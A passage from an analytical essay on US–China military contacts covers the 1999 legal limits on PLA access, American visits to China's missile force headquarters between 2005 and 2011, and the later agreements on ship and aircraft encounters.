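4. *Would the exposure be inappropriate?* A parked plane reveals little that isn't in published photographs. The center might reveal how many planes are ready to fly and how fast they could reinforce American bases in Asia.
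5. *Would it create a risk?* PLA planners could use those figures to work out how much time they would have in a war over Taiwan, so the center would.

The secretary should therefore approve the plane, the lecture and the drill, and refuse the center. But another secretary might also allow the center if its screens were switched off, because visitors would then see little more than desks. It would be hard to prove from the law's text that either secretary was wrong.

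In practice, secretaries of defense have allowed Chinese officers to see a good deal. The law was already in force when Chinese officers toured American aircraft carriers in 2006 and 2007. Carriers are among the clearest examples of force projection, so the Pentagon must have concluded that a guided tour was harmless.

### How Congress arrived at the wording

The law began with the leak of the 1999 exchange plan. Representative Dana Rohrabacher wrote to Defense Secretary Cohen about it twice that March, as Kan recounts. He objected in particular to events for PLA officers who worked in logistics, procurement, supply and chemical defense. He argued that these might help modernize the PLA at the expense of American allies and ultimately of American lives. A speaker in the Heritage Foundation's *Proper Scope, Purpose, and Utility of U.S. Relations China's Military* recalled similar worries about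 how many Chinese officers were attending seminars, watching exercises and visiting sites with critical tactical functions while tension over Taiwan was rising.

Espionage was another cause. Wortzel (1999) writes in *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China* that Congress felt compelled to act once it became clear that China had obtained American nuclear weapons technology through spying. This explains the mood in Congress better than it justifies the law, because limiting what invited officers may be shown does nothing to stop spies.

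Wortzel, a former military attaché in China, had better evidence from his own career. He watched American officers explain to Chinese air force personnel how to coordinate civilian air traffic with low-level bombing and aerial refueling. In 1988 an American general gave the PLA software for simulating battlefield command, over the objections of US diplomats in Beijing, and by 1999 a PLA college was using it to train future division commanders. These are one critic's recollections, but they describe practical military skills, which visiting officers can acquire more easily than weapons.

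In June 1999 Representative Tom DeLay, a Republican leader in the House, proposed a much stricter version of the law (Congressional Record, 1999). Congress softened it before passing it in October.

| Provision | DeLay's amendment | The law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Any contact that includes one of the 12 areas is banned | Only contacts that create a risk through inappropriate exposure are banned |
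| Land combat | "Field operations" | Only advanced combined-arms and joint operations |
| Supply | "Logistics" | Only advanced logistics |
| Experiments | Includes other activities "related to warfare" | Includes other activities related to "a transformation in warfare" |
| Catch-all | "Other warfighting capabilities" | "Other advanced capabilities" |
| Exemptions | Search-and-rescue and humanitarian exercises | The same exercises, and real operations |

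DeLay's version, read literally, would have stopped a Chinese supply officer from learning how an American base orders its food. It would have ended most visits to military units, whereas the final law lets the Pentagon hold any visit it is prepared to justify.

Neither version makes access depend on what China shows in return. A visit could be illegal even if China had fully reciprocated, and a harmless visit would be legal even if China never did. Members of Congress complained about the lack of reciprocity but did not require it in the law.

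### Who checks the secretary

Congress originally required the secretary to certify in writing, by December 31 each year, whether any contact that year had broken the law. It also required an annual report on the contacts, starting in 2001, that covered what each side expected to gain, the plans for the next 12 months, and the questions Chinese participants had asked. Asking for the questions was sensible, because they are a good guide to what China's military wants to learn.

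Congress also required a one-time report on past contacts, due by March 2000. The report had to list the PLA generals and admirals who had visited American bases since 1993, any part they had played in the killings of June 1989, and the sites that each country had refused to show the other. For 1999, Congress also wanted the receipts for expenses over $1,000.

This arrangement is weak because the secretary who approves a visit also certifies that it was legal. Kan mentions that someone more objective, inside or outside the Pentagon, could make that judgment instead. The section also sets no penalty for a breach.

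The best-known accusation that the law was broken concerns a PLA visit to Joint Forces Command in Virginia in August 2000. In their 2001 letter to Rumsfeld, Senator Smith and Rohrabacher called the visit a "violation". They also said that they had initiated the law and that the Clinton administration had "largely ignored" its spirit and intent.

The suspicion was reasonable because one of the command's jobs was to run joint warfighting experiments, but a delegation can visit a headquarters without seeing any of them. To prove a breach, the critics had to show that the visitors saw something they should not have and that this created a risk. Under DeLay's wording, they would only have had to show that the visit included the experiments.

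Congress has since changed the reporting duties but not the ban. In 2009 it folded the report on contacts into the Pentagon's annual report on China's military, which the 1999 act also created. In 2011 it added the certification to that report. That change appears under a different section number in U.S. Congress' *112th Congress Public Law 81*, the defense act for fiscal year 2012, although Kan's survey reports that it was left out of the final bill. The Pentagon therefore still has to tell Congress each year whether it has complied, and in 2014 it said it had.

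Section 1201 now consists of the ban, the 12 areas and the exemptions, all in their 1999 wording. They appear in PolicyRisk's *Exchange of Defense Personnel Between United States and Friendly Foreign Countries*, a copy of the relevant part of the US Code updated in April 2026. The government's edition, on govinfo, lists the same two amendments. The April copy doesn't incorporate the defense act for fiscal year 2026, so it doesn't show whether that act changed the section.

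### Whether the law is an obstacle

Chinese officials count the law among the "obstacles" to military relations, along with American arms sales to Taiwan and reconnaissance near China. Zhou (2015), in *FY 2000 Defense Authorization Act Now Handicaps the US Military*, went further, writing that nothing else had done such lasting damage to the relationship. Zhou also thought the law had failed, because the PLA had grown much stronger anyway, with weapons from China's own factories and exercises held alone and with Russia. The PLA did grow stronger in this way, but that doesn't show it would have learned nothing more from American bases, which Chinese officers presumably had a reason for asking to see.

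Zhou's complaint that the Pentagon applies the law selectively is stronger. He says Americans emphasize that the secretary may permit a contact when they want to learn about China's nuclear, space and cyber forces, but cite the law as an excuse when the PLA asks about something they would rather not show.

Zhou calls the secretary's discretion a "waiver authority", which isn't quite accurate because Section 1201 has no waiver. The law that banned arms sales to China after 1989 does have one, which President Obama used in 2010 to license a possible landing by a civilian-operated C-130 transport plane working on an oil spill. Under Section 1201, a secretary who approves a visit is deciding that the ban doesn't apply to it, rather than setting the ban aside. This distinction probably matters little to a Chinese officer whose request is refused.

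Zhou added that PLA officers could also use the law to embarrass Americans who ask for talks on nuclear, space or cyber matters, by replying that American law makes such talks "inappropriate". The retort is clever but rests on a poor reading of the law, which restricts what American forces reveal, not what they may ask. When the Pentagon official Richard Lawless complained to Congress in June 2007 about China's silence on nuclear talks, he also opposed any change to the law's limits, so he can't have thought that they prohibited the talks he wanted.

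Other senior Americans have been more willing to consider changing the law. At a House hearing in March 2006, Admiral Fallon, then head of Pacific Command, raised the possibility of relaxing it. In 2014, when Chinese ships first took part in RIMPAC, General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that Congress might relax the law, depending on how that exercise and other contacts went.

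Between those dates, Defense Secretary Robert Gates thought the law was not limiting anything. Admiral Robert Willard, a later head of Pacific Command, told Congress in January 2010 that he agreed with Gates that "no exchanges today approach the point" where the law would prohibit them. RAND found that the law ruled out most of what Chinese officers would value, but it was considering the exchanges the PLA would have liked, while Gates was talking about those that were taking place. Both could be right if planners never proposed visits that might break the law, since the visits that did take place would then all be well within it.

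Repealing the law might not give Chinese officers much more access, because the Pentagon was already refusing Chinese requests before Congress passed it, including the one to watch training in the California desert. The ban on arms exports would also remain. The Pentagon warned in 2013 that the PLA may learn technical details this ban is meant to protect when it trains with militaries that use American equipment.

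The secretary could also show the PLA more without a repeal, by judging more kinds of exposure to be appropriate. The difficulty is partly political, because the secretary would have to certify to Congress afterward that nothing had broken the law, and some members might disagree. In December 2014, a few months after Dempsey's suggestion, Representative Randy Forbes wrote to the defense secretary expressing concern about the contacts and asking for a review of the policy, according to a later edition of Kan's survey.

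## Visits to the headquarters of China's missile force

Between 2005 and 2011 at least four American delegations visited the headquarters of China's missile force, then called the Second Artillery. The PLA guards its nuclear weapons more closely than almost anything else, so these visits are a good test of how open it is willing to be. In the same years American officials tried, with much less success, to bring the force's commander, General Jing Zhiyuan, to US Strategic Command in Nebraska and to start regular talks with the PLA about nuclear strategy.

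### Rumsfeld's visit in 2005

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld visited the headquarters, in the Beijing suburb of Qinghe, on October 19, 2005. Jing told him that no foreigner had entered it in its 39-year history, AP reported, and Rumsfeld signed a guest book that was otherwise empty. The book was new, so its empty pages don't prove much, but Kan also lists Rumsfeld as the first foreign visitor.

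Jing used the meeting to disown a threat made that July by Zhu Chenghu, a major general and a dean at China's National Defense University. Zhu had told reporters that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if American forces aimed at targets on its territory, and that Americans should be prepared to lose hundreds of cities. Jing told Rumsfeld it was "completely groundless" to suggest that China was targeting any country, and repeated that China would not be the first to use nuclear weapons.

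Jing also said that his seat on the Central Military Commission put him in a position to clarify the matter, according to a Reuters report that the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis quoted in *2ND Artillery Launches PP Assault*. He did have more authority on it than Zhu, who taught officers, because Jing commanded the missiles and belonged to the body that would order their use. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Chinese officials had until then said that Zhu's comments did not reflect the government's view, but had not refuted them.

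Press reports differ on how much Rumsfeld learned from the slide briefing, and all rely on unnamed American officials. AP reported that Jing's operations chief, Senior Colonel Kang Honggui, described the force's structure and training but gave no missile numbers. Reuters reported a presentation on "organization and mission". The Washington Times reported that the briefing also covered weapons, including the submarine-launched JL-2 and the DF-31A, a longer-range version of a new mobile missile.

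These accounts are compatible because Kang could have named missiles without revealing how many China had. The mention of the JL-2 is puzzling, since the Second Artillery operated only land-based missiles. Kang may have mentioned it because it is related to the DF-31, or an official may have brought it up while explaining the slides to the reporter. Even in the fullest account, Rumsfeld heard the names of missiles but no quantities or locations.

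The state newspaper China Daily carried a version of the AP story, *China offers nuclear assurance to Rumsfeld* (2005). It kept the remark that the briefing had left out missile numbers but dropped AP's observation that some of the missiles could reach the United States. The editors presumably didn't find it embarrassing to withhold numbers from a guest.

### The refusal to show the Western Hills

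Rumsfeld's staff had also asked to see the military command center in the Western Hills outside Beijing. China refused, as it had refused to show Defense Secretary Cohen its national command center in 1998. The U.S. Department of Defense (2005) described the Western Hills site as an underground command post, widely considered China's equivalent of the Pentagon.

Qinghe was much less secret. Lewis (2005), in *Rumsfeld to Visit China's 2nd Artillery HQ*, noted that scientists who worked for the force usually printed its postal code on their papers. Drivers on the way to the Great Wall could see a large number two on the compound's walls. Lewis also cited a heavily redacted American intelligence report that placed the force's routine command center in the basement of the main building. According to the report, the command staff would work alongside the PLA's General Staff in a crisis, which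 Lewis took to mean that the force would run a war from somewhere else.

If so, China showed Rumsfeld a peacetime office and refused to show him a place from which it might direct a war. The argument that secrecy protects the weaker side explains this refusal well. A visitor to an underground command post might learn how deep it is, how many entrances it has or how it communicates with the missile bases. Such details would help an attacker, and a visit to a conference room at Qinghe would reveal very little of that kind.

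### Skelton's visit in 2007

Representative Ike Skelton, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, took six other members of Congress to Qinghe on August 27, 2007. Jing told them they were the second foreign group to visit, after Rumsfeld's. The fullest record of the meeting is a confidential cable, U.S. Embassy Beijing's *China Nuclear Force Commander Reiterates "No First Use" Policy to CODEL Skelton* (2007) ("CODEL" means congressional delegation). It is better evidence than the 2005 press reports because diplomats wrote it for their own government and the delegation approved the text.

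The Americans again saw slides. Jing's new head of operations, Senior Colonel Li Longhu, explained the force's departments, training and ranks. Li named five types of nuclear missile, the DF-3, DF-4, DF-5, DF-21 and DF-31, and two conventional ones, the DF-11 and DF-15. The cable records no numbers for any of them. Jing said that China kept its nuclear deterrent at the minimum level necessary and that the no-first-use policy would "never change".

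Jing was more informative about how China controlled its weapons. Representative John Spratt worried that saboteurs might get at missiles that moved by road and rail. Jing replied that an accidental or unauthorized launch was "definitely impossible". The Central Military Commission controlled the force directly, and three people had to sign its orders: the commander, the chief of staff and the political commissar, who represented the Communist Party. Jing said even he had to apply for access to launch facilities and that his staff escorted him there.

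The visitors could not check China's account of its warhead safeguards, but such details can reassure a rival. American planners have reason to worry about a rogue Chinese officer or a stolen warhead, and describing the safeguards addresses that worry without revealing where the missiles are. China could probably say much more about these safeguards at little risk to its forces.

Jing did not answer other questions directly. When Delegate Madeleine Bordallo asked why China was making large numbers of nuclear weapons, he replied that the danger lay in the people who controlled weapons, not in the weapons themselves. When Skelton asked what he most feared might go wrong, Jing said that superiors in the force trusted their subordinates.

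Representative Jeff Flake asked how the hundreds of missiles facing Taiwan fitted with a defensive posture. Jing acknowledged that China had deployed conventional missiles there. He said they were aimed at supporters of Taiwan's independence and that China would not necessarily use them. Chinese officers usually explain intentions, and Jing was doing so for a deployment the Americans already knew about.

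The missile force opened one other site to Americans in this period, its school for noncommissioned officers in Wuhan. Senior American sergeants and petty officers visited the school during their tour of China in June 2008.

### The invitation to General Jing

Skelton suggested that the Second Artillery begin a dialogue with Strategic Command, and Jing said he thought a visit would help to build trust. General James Cartwright, then the head of Strategic Command, had invited Jing more than a year earlier. President Bush had also raised the subject with President Hu Jintao at their summit in April 2006.

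Accounts differ on what Hu promised. The Washington Times (2011) reported that Bush had asked Hu to send the missile force's commander, Jing, and that Hu had agreed. The Pentagon official Richard Lawless spoke more cautiously to Congress in June 2007 of Hu's "stated interest" in nuclear talks. Jing set no date for a visit. Chinese officials blamed scheduling problems and a coming Communist Party conference, but Jing had visited several South American countries in December 2006, according to The Washington Times (2007).

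The South American trip shows that Jing was free to travel, but not who was keeping him away from Nebraska. There were two suspicions about Hu, which are hard to reconcile. Defense officials doubted Hu's word, according to a second report in The Washington Times (2007). Kan notes that the PLA's refusal also raised questions about whether Hu controlled the military. Or Hu may have agreed to another president's suggestion out of politeness and never ordered anyone to act on it.

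Kan gives some reasons the PLA itself may have had. It apparently regarded the Second Artillery as an operational unit with no role in discussing nuclear policy, which would mean the Americans were inviting the wrong person for that discussion. Jing had described the force to Skelton in similar terms, as an organ that carried out the commission's orders. The PLA also seems to have thought that China's deterrent rested partly on uncertainty.

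But Jing did discuss nuclear policy with his American guests at Qinghe, so the subject can't have been entirely off limits to him. The difference may have been who controlled the meeting. At Qinghe the PLA chose the slides and the speakers, and Jing could end a difficult line of questioning. In Nebraska he would have been the guest of officers who had spent their careers on nuclear war plans and had built up questions for him over years. This would also explain why Americans, who usually complained that Chinese officers saw too much in the United States, complained this time that one would not come.

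### Nuclear talks from 2007 to 2010

The PLA took some smaller steps. In December 2007 it included Yang Zhiguo, a deputy chief of staff of the Second Artillery, in its delegation to the annual defense talks in Washington. In April 2008 the two militaries held their first talks on nuclear strategy and policy, which they described as talks among experts.

American officials disagreed about how well these contacts were going. In September 2008 the Pentagon's press secretary, Geoff Morrell, said they were going "better than we had anticipated". Other officials told The Washington Times (2008) that the discussions were tightly scripted and that the Chinese would not describe their nuclear doctrine beyond repeating their promise of no first use. They thought China feared that even basic data would help the United States counter its missiles, and that China wanted to use the talks to limit American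 missile defenses.

Despite Morrell's optimism, the PLA suspended some exchanges that October over American arms sales to Taiwan. In August 2010 the Pentagon told Congress that the PLA had not agreed to another round of nuclear talks since April 2008. Semi-official meetings sponsored by a Pentagon agency continued, as did American briefings. In December 2010 the Pentagon briefed the PLA on its latest reviews of nuclear weapons, missile defense and space, using the same presentations it had given to allies. The PLA briefed the Pentagon on its own strategy and modernization.

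The Chinese general who visited Strategic Command in this period was Xu Caihou, not Jing. Xu, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, stopped there briefly in October 2009 while touring the United States, as the guest of its commander, General Kevin Chilton. Kan lists this as the first PLA visit of its kind. Defense Secretary Robert Gates used Xu's trip to ask for a second round of nuclear talks.

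AFP's *US defence chief hails 'successful' China visit* (2011) called Xu's stop "equivalent" to an American defense secretary's visit to Qinghe. Xu was senior to Jing, so the stop was equivalent in rank, but he did not run the missile force, and Strategic Command was only one of several places on his itinerary. DVIDS, the US military's news service, reported that the Pentagon had also announced the whole trip as the return for a visit Gates had made to China two years earlier. The trip could therefore count as reciprocity for Gates's visit, Rumsfeld's, or both.

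### Gates's visit in 2011

Gates visited the headquarters on January 12, 2011. Guan Youfei, a Chinese defense ministry official, told state media that the PLA had arranged the tour at Gates's request. At a press conference in Beijing two days earlier, Gates had called the visit a "key opportunity to advance our discussion of nuclear strategy", according to the text published by Defence IQ. A State Department email published by The Black Vault (2016), an archive of released government documents, shows that American and Chinese officials had negotiated their opening remarks in advance, so Chinese officials had probably seen that description of the visit and let it stand.

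The Chinese were much less willing to commit to talks. Gates proposed a regular dialogue on nuclear forces, missile defense, space and cyber operations. Defense Minister Liang Guanglie replied on January 10 that China had "noticed" the proposal and was studying it, and that the two countries already had many forms of dialogue. John Tkacik, a former State Department specialist on China, told The Washington Times that "consider and study" was diplomatic language for no. But Gates told reporters the next day that the Chinese were taking the idea seriously (Garamone, in *Gates*).

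That same day Chinese media published photographs of what they described as the first flight of the J-20 stealth fighter. When Gates asked about it at their meeting, Hu seemed surprised and assured him that the flight had nothing to do with the visit. Gates played down the flight in public, but in his memoirs he called it a "politically portentous stunt" by the PLA, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Robert Gates on China*.

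Whatever the motive for the flight, the PLA let the world see a new weapon without explaining it. The next morning it explained its nuclear policy to Gates, but no report shows that he saw a weapon.

Gates said afterward that he and Jing had talked about no first use, command and control, and China's overall approach to conflict. He called the conversation "pretty wide ranging" and "pretty open" (U.S. Department of Defense's *Media Availability with Secretary Gates at the Great Wall of China* (2011)). The PLA may have expected less from the meeting, since Kan notes that it issued a press statement summing up Gates's trip before he met Jing.

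Chinese commentators valued the visit for the message it sent. Luo Yuan said it demonstrated that China's nuclear forces were for self-defense, and repeated his 2007 view that transparency about intentions mattered more than transparency about capabilities. Peng Guangqian, a military strategist in Beijing, wanted the tour to both reassure and deter the Americans. He hoped Gates would recognize that the missiles were defensive and limited in scale, but also effective in a counterattack (Cheng (2011), in *Gates visits nuclear center*).

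### What became of Jing's acceptance

Gates announced at the Great Wall that Jing had accepted the invitation to visit Strategic Command. *Gates says China relations ready for next level* (Garamone, 2011), an American military news report, added that Jing would go later that year. Gates was the only source for this, and China Daily attributed its own report of the acceptance to him.

Later official statements did not confirm a PLA visit to Strategic Command or a strategic dialogue. The joint statement that Hu and President Obama issued in Washington on January 19 included neither. On April 27 a PLA spokesman would not acknowledge that China was even considering either.

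The two governments nevertheless held their first Strategic Security Dialogue 12 days later, during annual economic and diplomatic talks in Washington on May 9 and 10. It brought PLA officers and Chinese diplomats into the same meeting. The Pentagon credited the dialogue to Gates's proposal. General Cartwright, who had first invited Jing five years before and was now vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took part. But Kan reports that the two sides discussed only one of the four subjects Gates had proposed, cyber operations, and that they also discussed disputes at sea.

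A leader of the missile force also came to the United States that month. General Chen Bingde, the PLA's chief of general staff, arrived on May 15 for a week-long visit and brought Zhang Haiyang, the Second Artillery's political commissar. Jing said the commissar was one of the three people who signed the force's orders, so Zhang was about as senior a guest as Jing would have been. Kan lists a naval base, an air base and two army posts among the delegation's stops, but not Strategic Command. This suggests that the PLA objected less to sending a missile officer to the United States than to what the Americans wanted from a visit to Strategic Command in Nebraska.

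Jing was host again on July 10, when Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, went to Qinghe and saw a CSS-7 short-range missile on its mobile launcher. His staff understood that no Western military leader had seen one there before (Parrish (2011), in *Mullen Cites Importance of U.S.-China Relationship*). Mullen said he was the first visitor to see "some specific details", and that General Chen had made this a priority (Pellerin (2011), in *Mullen*).

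This was more than Rumsfeld, Skelton or Gates had reported seeing. Chinese state media presented it as progress, with Xinhua's *Mullen visits China's artillery force headquarters* (2011) describing a force that was further increasing its transparency to foreign militaries. However, CSS-7 is the American name for the DF-11, which Li had listed in 2007 as a conventional missile, and none of the four delegations is known to have seen a nuclear missile.

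Up to November 2013, Kan's chronology records no American visit to the headquarters after Mullen's, and no visit to Strategic Command by Jing or any successor. Either could have happened later without much publicity, but the Pentagon's account of contacts in 2024 lists no such visit. The contacts that have continued are at a lower level. On November 2 and 3, 2026, for example, a Pentagon official met a senior colonel from the PLA's cooperation office in Washington to discuss crisis communications (Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026)).

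### Signals or ceremony

Mullen made the usual argument for such visits, that a crisis is more likely to end well if the people involved already have a relationship. The argument is weaker for the missile force than for other parts of the PLA. By Jing's account, his job was to carry out the commission's orders, so an American who called him in a crisis would have reached someone with no authority to negotiate.

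A better argument is that a commander's word carries some weight. Jing's 2005 rejection of Zhu's threat against the United States was useful because he made it in person to the US defense secretary. Zhu had also dismissed the no-first-use policy, and some other PLA officers had written about conditions under which China might need to use nuclear weapons first. Americans therefore had reason to ask whether the officers who would fire the missiles accepted the policy.

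In the Arms Control Association's *Chickens Talking With Ducks*, Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that American officials pressed so hard to meet the Second Artillery's leaders partly because some Americans had read the force's writings and expected its officers to see no first use much as those Americans did, as a promise with exceptions. At Qinghe, American visitors heard the official policy every time. This is only slight evidence that the force's leaders accepted the policy, because a general with private doubts was unlikely to share them with foreign visitors in front of his own staff.

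The same problem affects everything Jing said about policy. China would have offered Rumsfeld the slides, the assurance and the guest book whether or not it meant to keep its promise. The visits did signal the state of political relations, because by opening Qinghe, China showed that it wanted two upcoming summits to go well. Rumsfeld came a month before President Bush was due in Beijing. Gates came a week before Hu's state visit to Washington, and Kan thinks that the PLA chose the date partly to improve the atmosphere for it.

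Critics of the visits, such as Tkacik, thought the Americans had been too indulgent. Tkacik said the Americans had given the PLA briefings and tours for 20 years without demanding anything in return, and so had received nothing. The history of the invitation partly supports him. After Jing failed to come in 2006, American leaders went to Qinghe three more times, and there is no sign that any of them made Jing's return visit a condition. Setting conditions had worked for Mullen in 2007, when he postponed a trip to China until the PLA offered him better access.

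Insisting that Jing travel first might not have worked here. The PLA wanted Mullen's visit in 2007, but nothing suggests that it wanted Americans at Qinghe badly enough to send Jing to Nebraska in exchange. Gates had asked for his own tour. If he had refused to go until Jing visited Nebraska, most likely neither trip would have happened.

The Carnegie Endowment (2011) explained the Second Artillery's reluctance differently. It compared the force with China's nuclear scientists and concluded that each organization's approach to nuclear dialogue depended mainly on its expertise. On this view, the Americans would have done better to help the force develop officers who could discuss arms control than to keep inviting its commander. That would have been slow, and the closest recorded example is the sergeants' visit to Wuhan.

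The visits produced no figure for China's arsenal, and Jing's general statements about its size are now out of date. In 2007 he told Skelton's group that China's nuclear development was limited because China was a developing country. The force has since grown quickly. Jing may have described the policy of the time accurately, since by Zhang's account China's leaders settled the scale of that growth several years after the last of these visits. He could not bind their later decisions. His other assurance, no first use, is still China's declared policy in 2026.

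Regular nuclear talks might have been more useful than either assurance, because the two militaries could have used them to settle practical questions, such as how much notice to give before a missile test. The two countries were still arguing about this in public in August 2026, when China's ambassador told a disarmament conference in Geneva that the American complaint about short notice of the July submarine missile test was "political manipulation" (CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026)).

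## Why China accepts rules for encounters more readily than disclosure

China and the United States have agreed on how their warships and military aircraft should behave when they meet, although China still won't say how many nuclear warheads it has. These *encounter rules* cover, for example, which radio frequency to use, how to announce a maneuver and where not to point a laser. They avoid most of what Chinese officers dislike about disclosure, because they apply equally to both sides, however strong each is, and following them reveals nothing about either side's weapons. Each crew can also see whether the other is following the rules, so neither government has to admit inspectors or hand over data.

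But China was slow to accept such rules. When it agreed to some in November 2014, an article on U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's website noted that China had long opposed an encounters agreement because signing one would imply that China and the United States were rivals, as the Americans and Soviets had been. The agreements China signed have large gaps, and the PLA has not always followed them.

### Talks before rules

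The United States and the Soviet Union signed an Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of collisions and close passes. In May 1968, for example, a Soviet bomber flying past the American carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the bomber (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The 1972 agreement barred each navy from simulating attacks on the other's ships.

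The first US–China agreement on military encounters, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, committed the two militaries to annual talks but set no rules for encounters. Defense Secretary Cohen signed it in Beijing in January 1998. The talks were to cover matters such as search and rescue and how ships should communicate. The preamble to the later *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014) quotes the 1998 agreement's purpose, which was to promote "common understandings" about what the two forces do "when operating in accordance with international law". That wording let both governments sign without settling whether the law allows American surveillance off China's coast.

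The talks achieved little. An American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, and Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships in March and May 2009. FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) called the 1998 agreement "evidently inadequate" and expressed hope that the 2009 dispute would lead to an agreement like the American–Soviet one. Pedrozo, a former legal adviser to Pacific Command, opposed the idea in an article subtitled "A Recipe for Disaster".

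China accepted a hotline before it accepted any rules. It agreed to one in November 2007, after long American efforts, and the two militaries signed the agreement for the Defense Telephone Link in February 2008. In September 2015 they added procedures for using it in a crisis, which MarineLink described as a way to speed up high-level communication. The link commits China to very little, because the speaker decides what to reveal and nobody has to answer. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Admiral John Aquilino, then head of Indo-Pacific Command, said in December 2023 that he had been asking to speak to his Chinese counterparts for nearly three years. The two sides used the link in 2024 for the video call between Indo-Pacific Command and China's Southern Theater Command. But the Pentagon reported that late that year the PLA ignored the chairman of the Joint Chiefs' request for a call.

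The first actual rules came in April 2014, when the heads of 21 Pacific navies met in China and approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The code gives ships standard signals and phrases, and lists actions a prudent commander avoids, such as aiming guns or fire-control radar at another ship. Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* quotes a US Pacific Fleet official who valued the code as another way for navies to make their intentions clear. The code is voluntary, and it doesn't apply to coast guards or other civilian vessels, which NDTV reported China has increasingly used to support its territorial claims.

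### The rules for ships and aircraft

Presidents Obama and Xi discussed rules for military encounters when they met in California in June 2013. A dangerous intercept in August 2014 made the American government more eager for an agreement. That November, the two defense ministries signed two memoranda of understanding, one on rules of behavior for encounters and one on giving notice of military activities.

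The Center for Maritime Strategy published an American negotiator's account of the talks on the rules. When the negotiator began by describing their task as settling how the two navies should behave, a Chinese admiral named Li interrupted. Li said they were there because only Xi and Obama should decide whether their countries went to war, not "men in the bridge of a ship" or in a cockpit. The American agreed, and the talks then went well.

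The admiral's reason for wanting rules does not depend on how strong the PLA is, because a party that insists on controlling its military closely has good reason to stop a captain or a pilot from starting a war by accident. *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters* (Glaser, 2015) similarly gives much of the credit for the deal to Xi's recognition that an accident could damage relations with the United States. Glaser describes the 1998 talks as "essentially moribund" until Xi came to power in late 2012.

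The agreement also gave China some status. Zhou (2015), in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, wrote that it put the two militaries on something like an equal footing even though China's was far behind. Two American critics, Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), disliked this benefit. In *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*, they called the later rules for aircraft a "trophy" of great-power status for China. If they are right, China had changed its view, since it had once avoided an encounters agreement because of the comparison with the Soviet Union.

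The November 2014 rules covered only encounters between ships. The two ministries added rules for aircraft in a supplement signed on September 15 and 18, 2015. Under these rules, according to Glaser, pilots should identify themselves, say how they intend to maneuver, and speak English on the international distress frequencies. They should not approach another aircraft at an uncontrolled speed, restrict its ability to maneuver safely, or use a laser in a way that could harm people or equipment. They should also avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", although The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents* found no evidence that insults had contributed to any recent encounter.

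Under the rules, an aircraft intercepting another should keep a safe distance, and the intercepted aircraft should avoid reckless maneuvers. Kraska and Pedrozo objected to the second duty because it recalled China's version of the 2001 collision, in which the slow American plane had supposedly turned into the fighter. They feared it would help China shift some of the blame for future accidents. It might, but the interceptor's duty is more important, and near China's coast the interceptor is nearly always a Chinese fighter. In practice, rules that are the same for both sides therefore require more of the PLA.

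The rules also leave pilots a lot of freedom. Glaser noted that the supplement sets no minimum distance and that several provisions apply only "if mission permits". This exception is useful to Americans too. In Glaser's example, an American bomber might cross the area over the East China Sea where China demands that aircraft identify themselves. Its crew would probably not answer a Chinese interceptor, because the purpose of the flight would be to show that the United States doesn't accept such demands.

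Without a minimum distance, it is harder to tell whether a pilot has broken the rules, because crews can see how close another plane comes but may not agree on what is safe. Even American accounts of one encounter can differ on the distance. Glaser wrote that the Chinese fighter in August 2014 came within 30 feet of the American patrol plane, while Kraska and Pedrozo wrote that it came within 50 feet.

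The rules are also not legally binding. Kraska and Pedrozo thought this made them worse than useless, because both countries already had a legal duty to fly with "due regard" for other aircraft. They argued that telling pilots they "should" do what the law already required made the law look optional. This seems overstated. China was already intercepting American planes dangerously while that duty was in force, so it is hard to see what harm the weaker wording did. A written list of specific acts to avoid is also easier to discuss after an incident than a duty of due regard.

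### The memorandum on notice

The other 2014 memorandum, the *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014), is closer to disclosure. It fixes the procedures but leaves each side almost free to choose what to reveal. Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *In Confidence* explains the idea behind both memoranda, which is that rivals who know more about each other's military intentions are less likely to misread them dangerously.

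| Subject | What the memorandum provides | What each side can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and strategy | Briefings on white papers, speeches and other announcements | Which ones to explain, and whether to do so before publication |
| Military exercises | Written invitations at least eight weeks ahead | Which exercises to open, and what observers do there |
| Yearly review | Lists of past notifications, and a joint report by a group that colonels lead | Whether to agree to a public statement |
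| Duration | No time limit | When to leave, by written notice |

Despite what the title might suggest, neither of the two original annexes requires notice of troop movements, deployments or missile launches. The first annex covers transparency of intentions, which China has always found easier to provide. It goes further than an ordinary white paper because either side can ask to meet the paper's main authors. The second sets up visits controlled by the host. It calls for "reciprocal access" to exercises and "steadily increasing openness", but participation is voluntary. Host control also suits the Pentagon, which has to keep Chinese observers within the limits of Section 1201.

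Each side also promised not to share what it learned with third parties unless the other consented in writing. This assurance of confidentiality could have made the PLA more willing to talk. The restriction also makes it hard for anyone outside the two defense ministries to judge whether they exchange notices equally, or whether the notices contain anything new.

### A launch agreement with Russia

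China has gone further with Russia. In October 2009 the two governments agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches, and in December 2020 they extended the agreement for ten years. A launch notice discloses little, but the other side learns when to watch a test and can collect data on the missile more easily.

Military weakness alone doesn't explain why China was more willing to share information with Russia than with the United States. In 2009 Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads and China had a few hundred at most. China evidently trusted Russia more. The two countries also share a long border, and either might have only minutes to decide whether a missile coming toward it was a test.

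The Indo-Pacific Command article shows that American officials hoped for a launch notification agreement with China in 2014. Without one, China could choose how much notice to give the United States of its 2024 and 2026 tests, and what information to include in it. This comparison suggests that China considers its relations with the other country, as well as how much an agreement reveals, when deciding whether to accept it.

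### Whether pilots followed the rules
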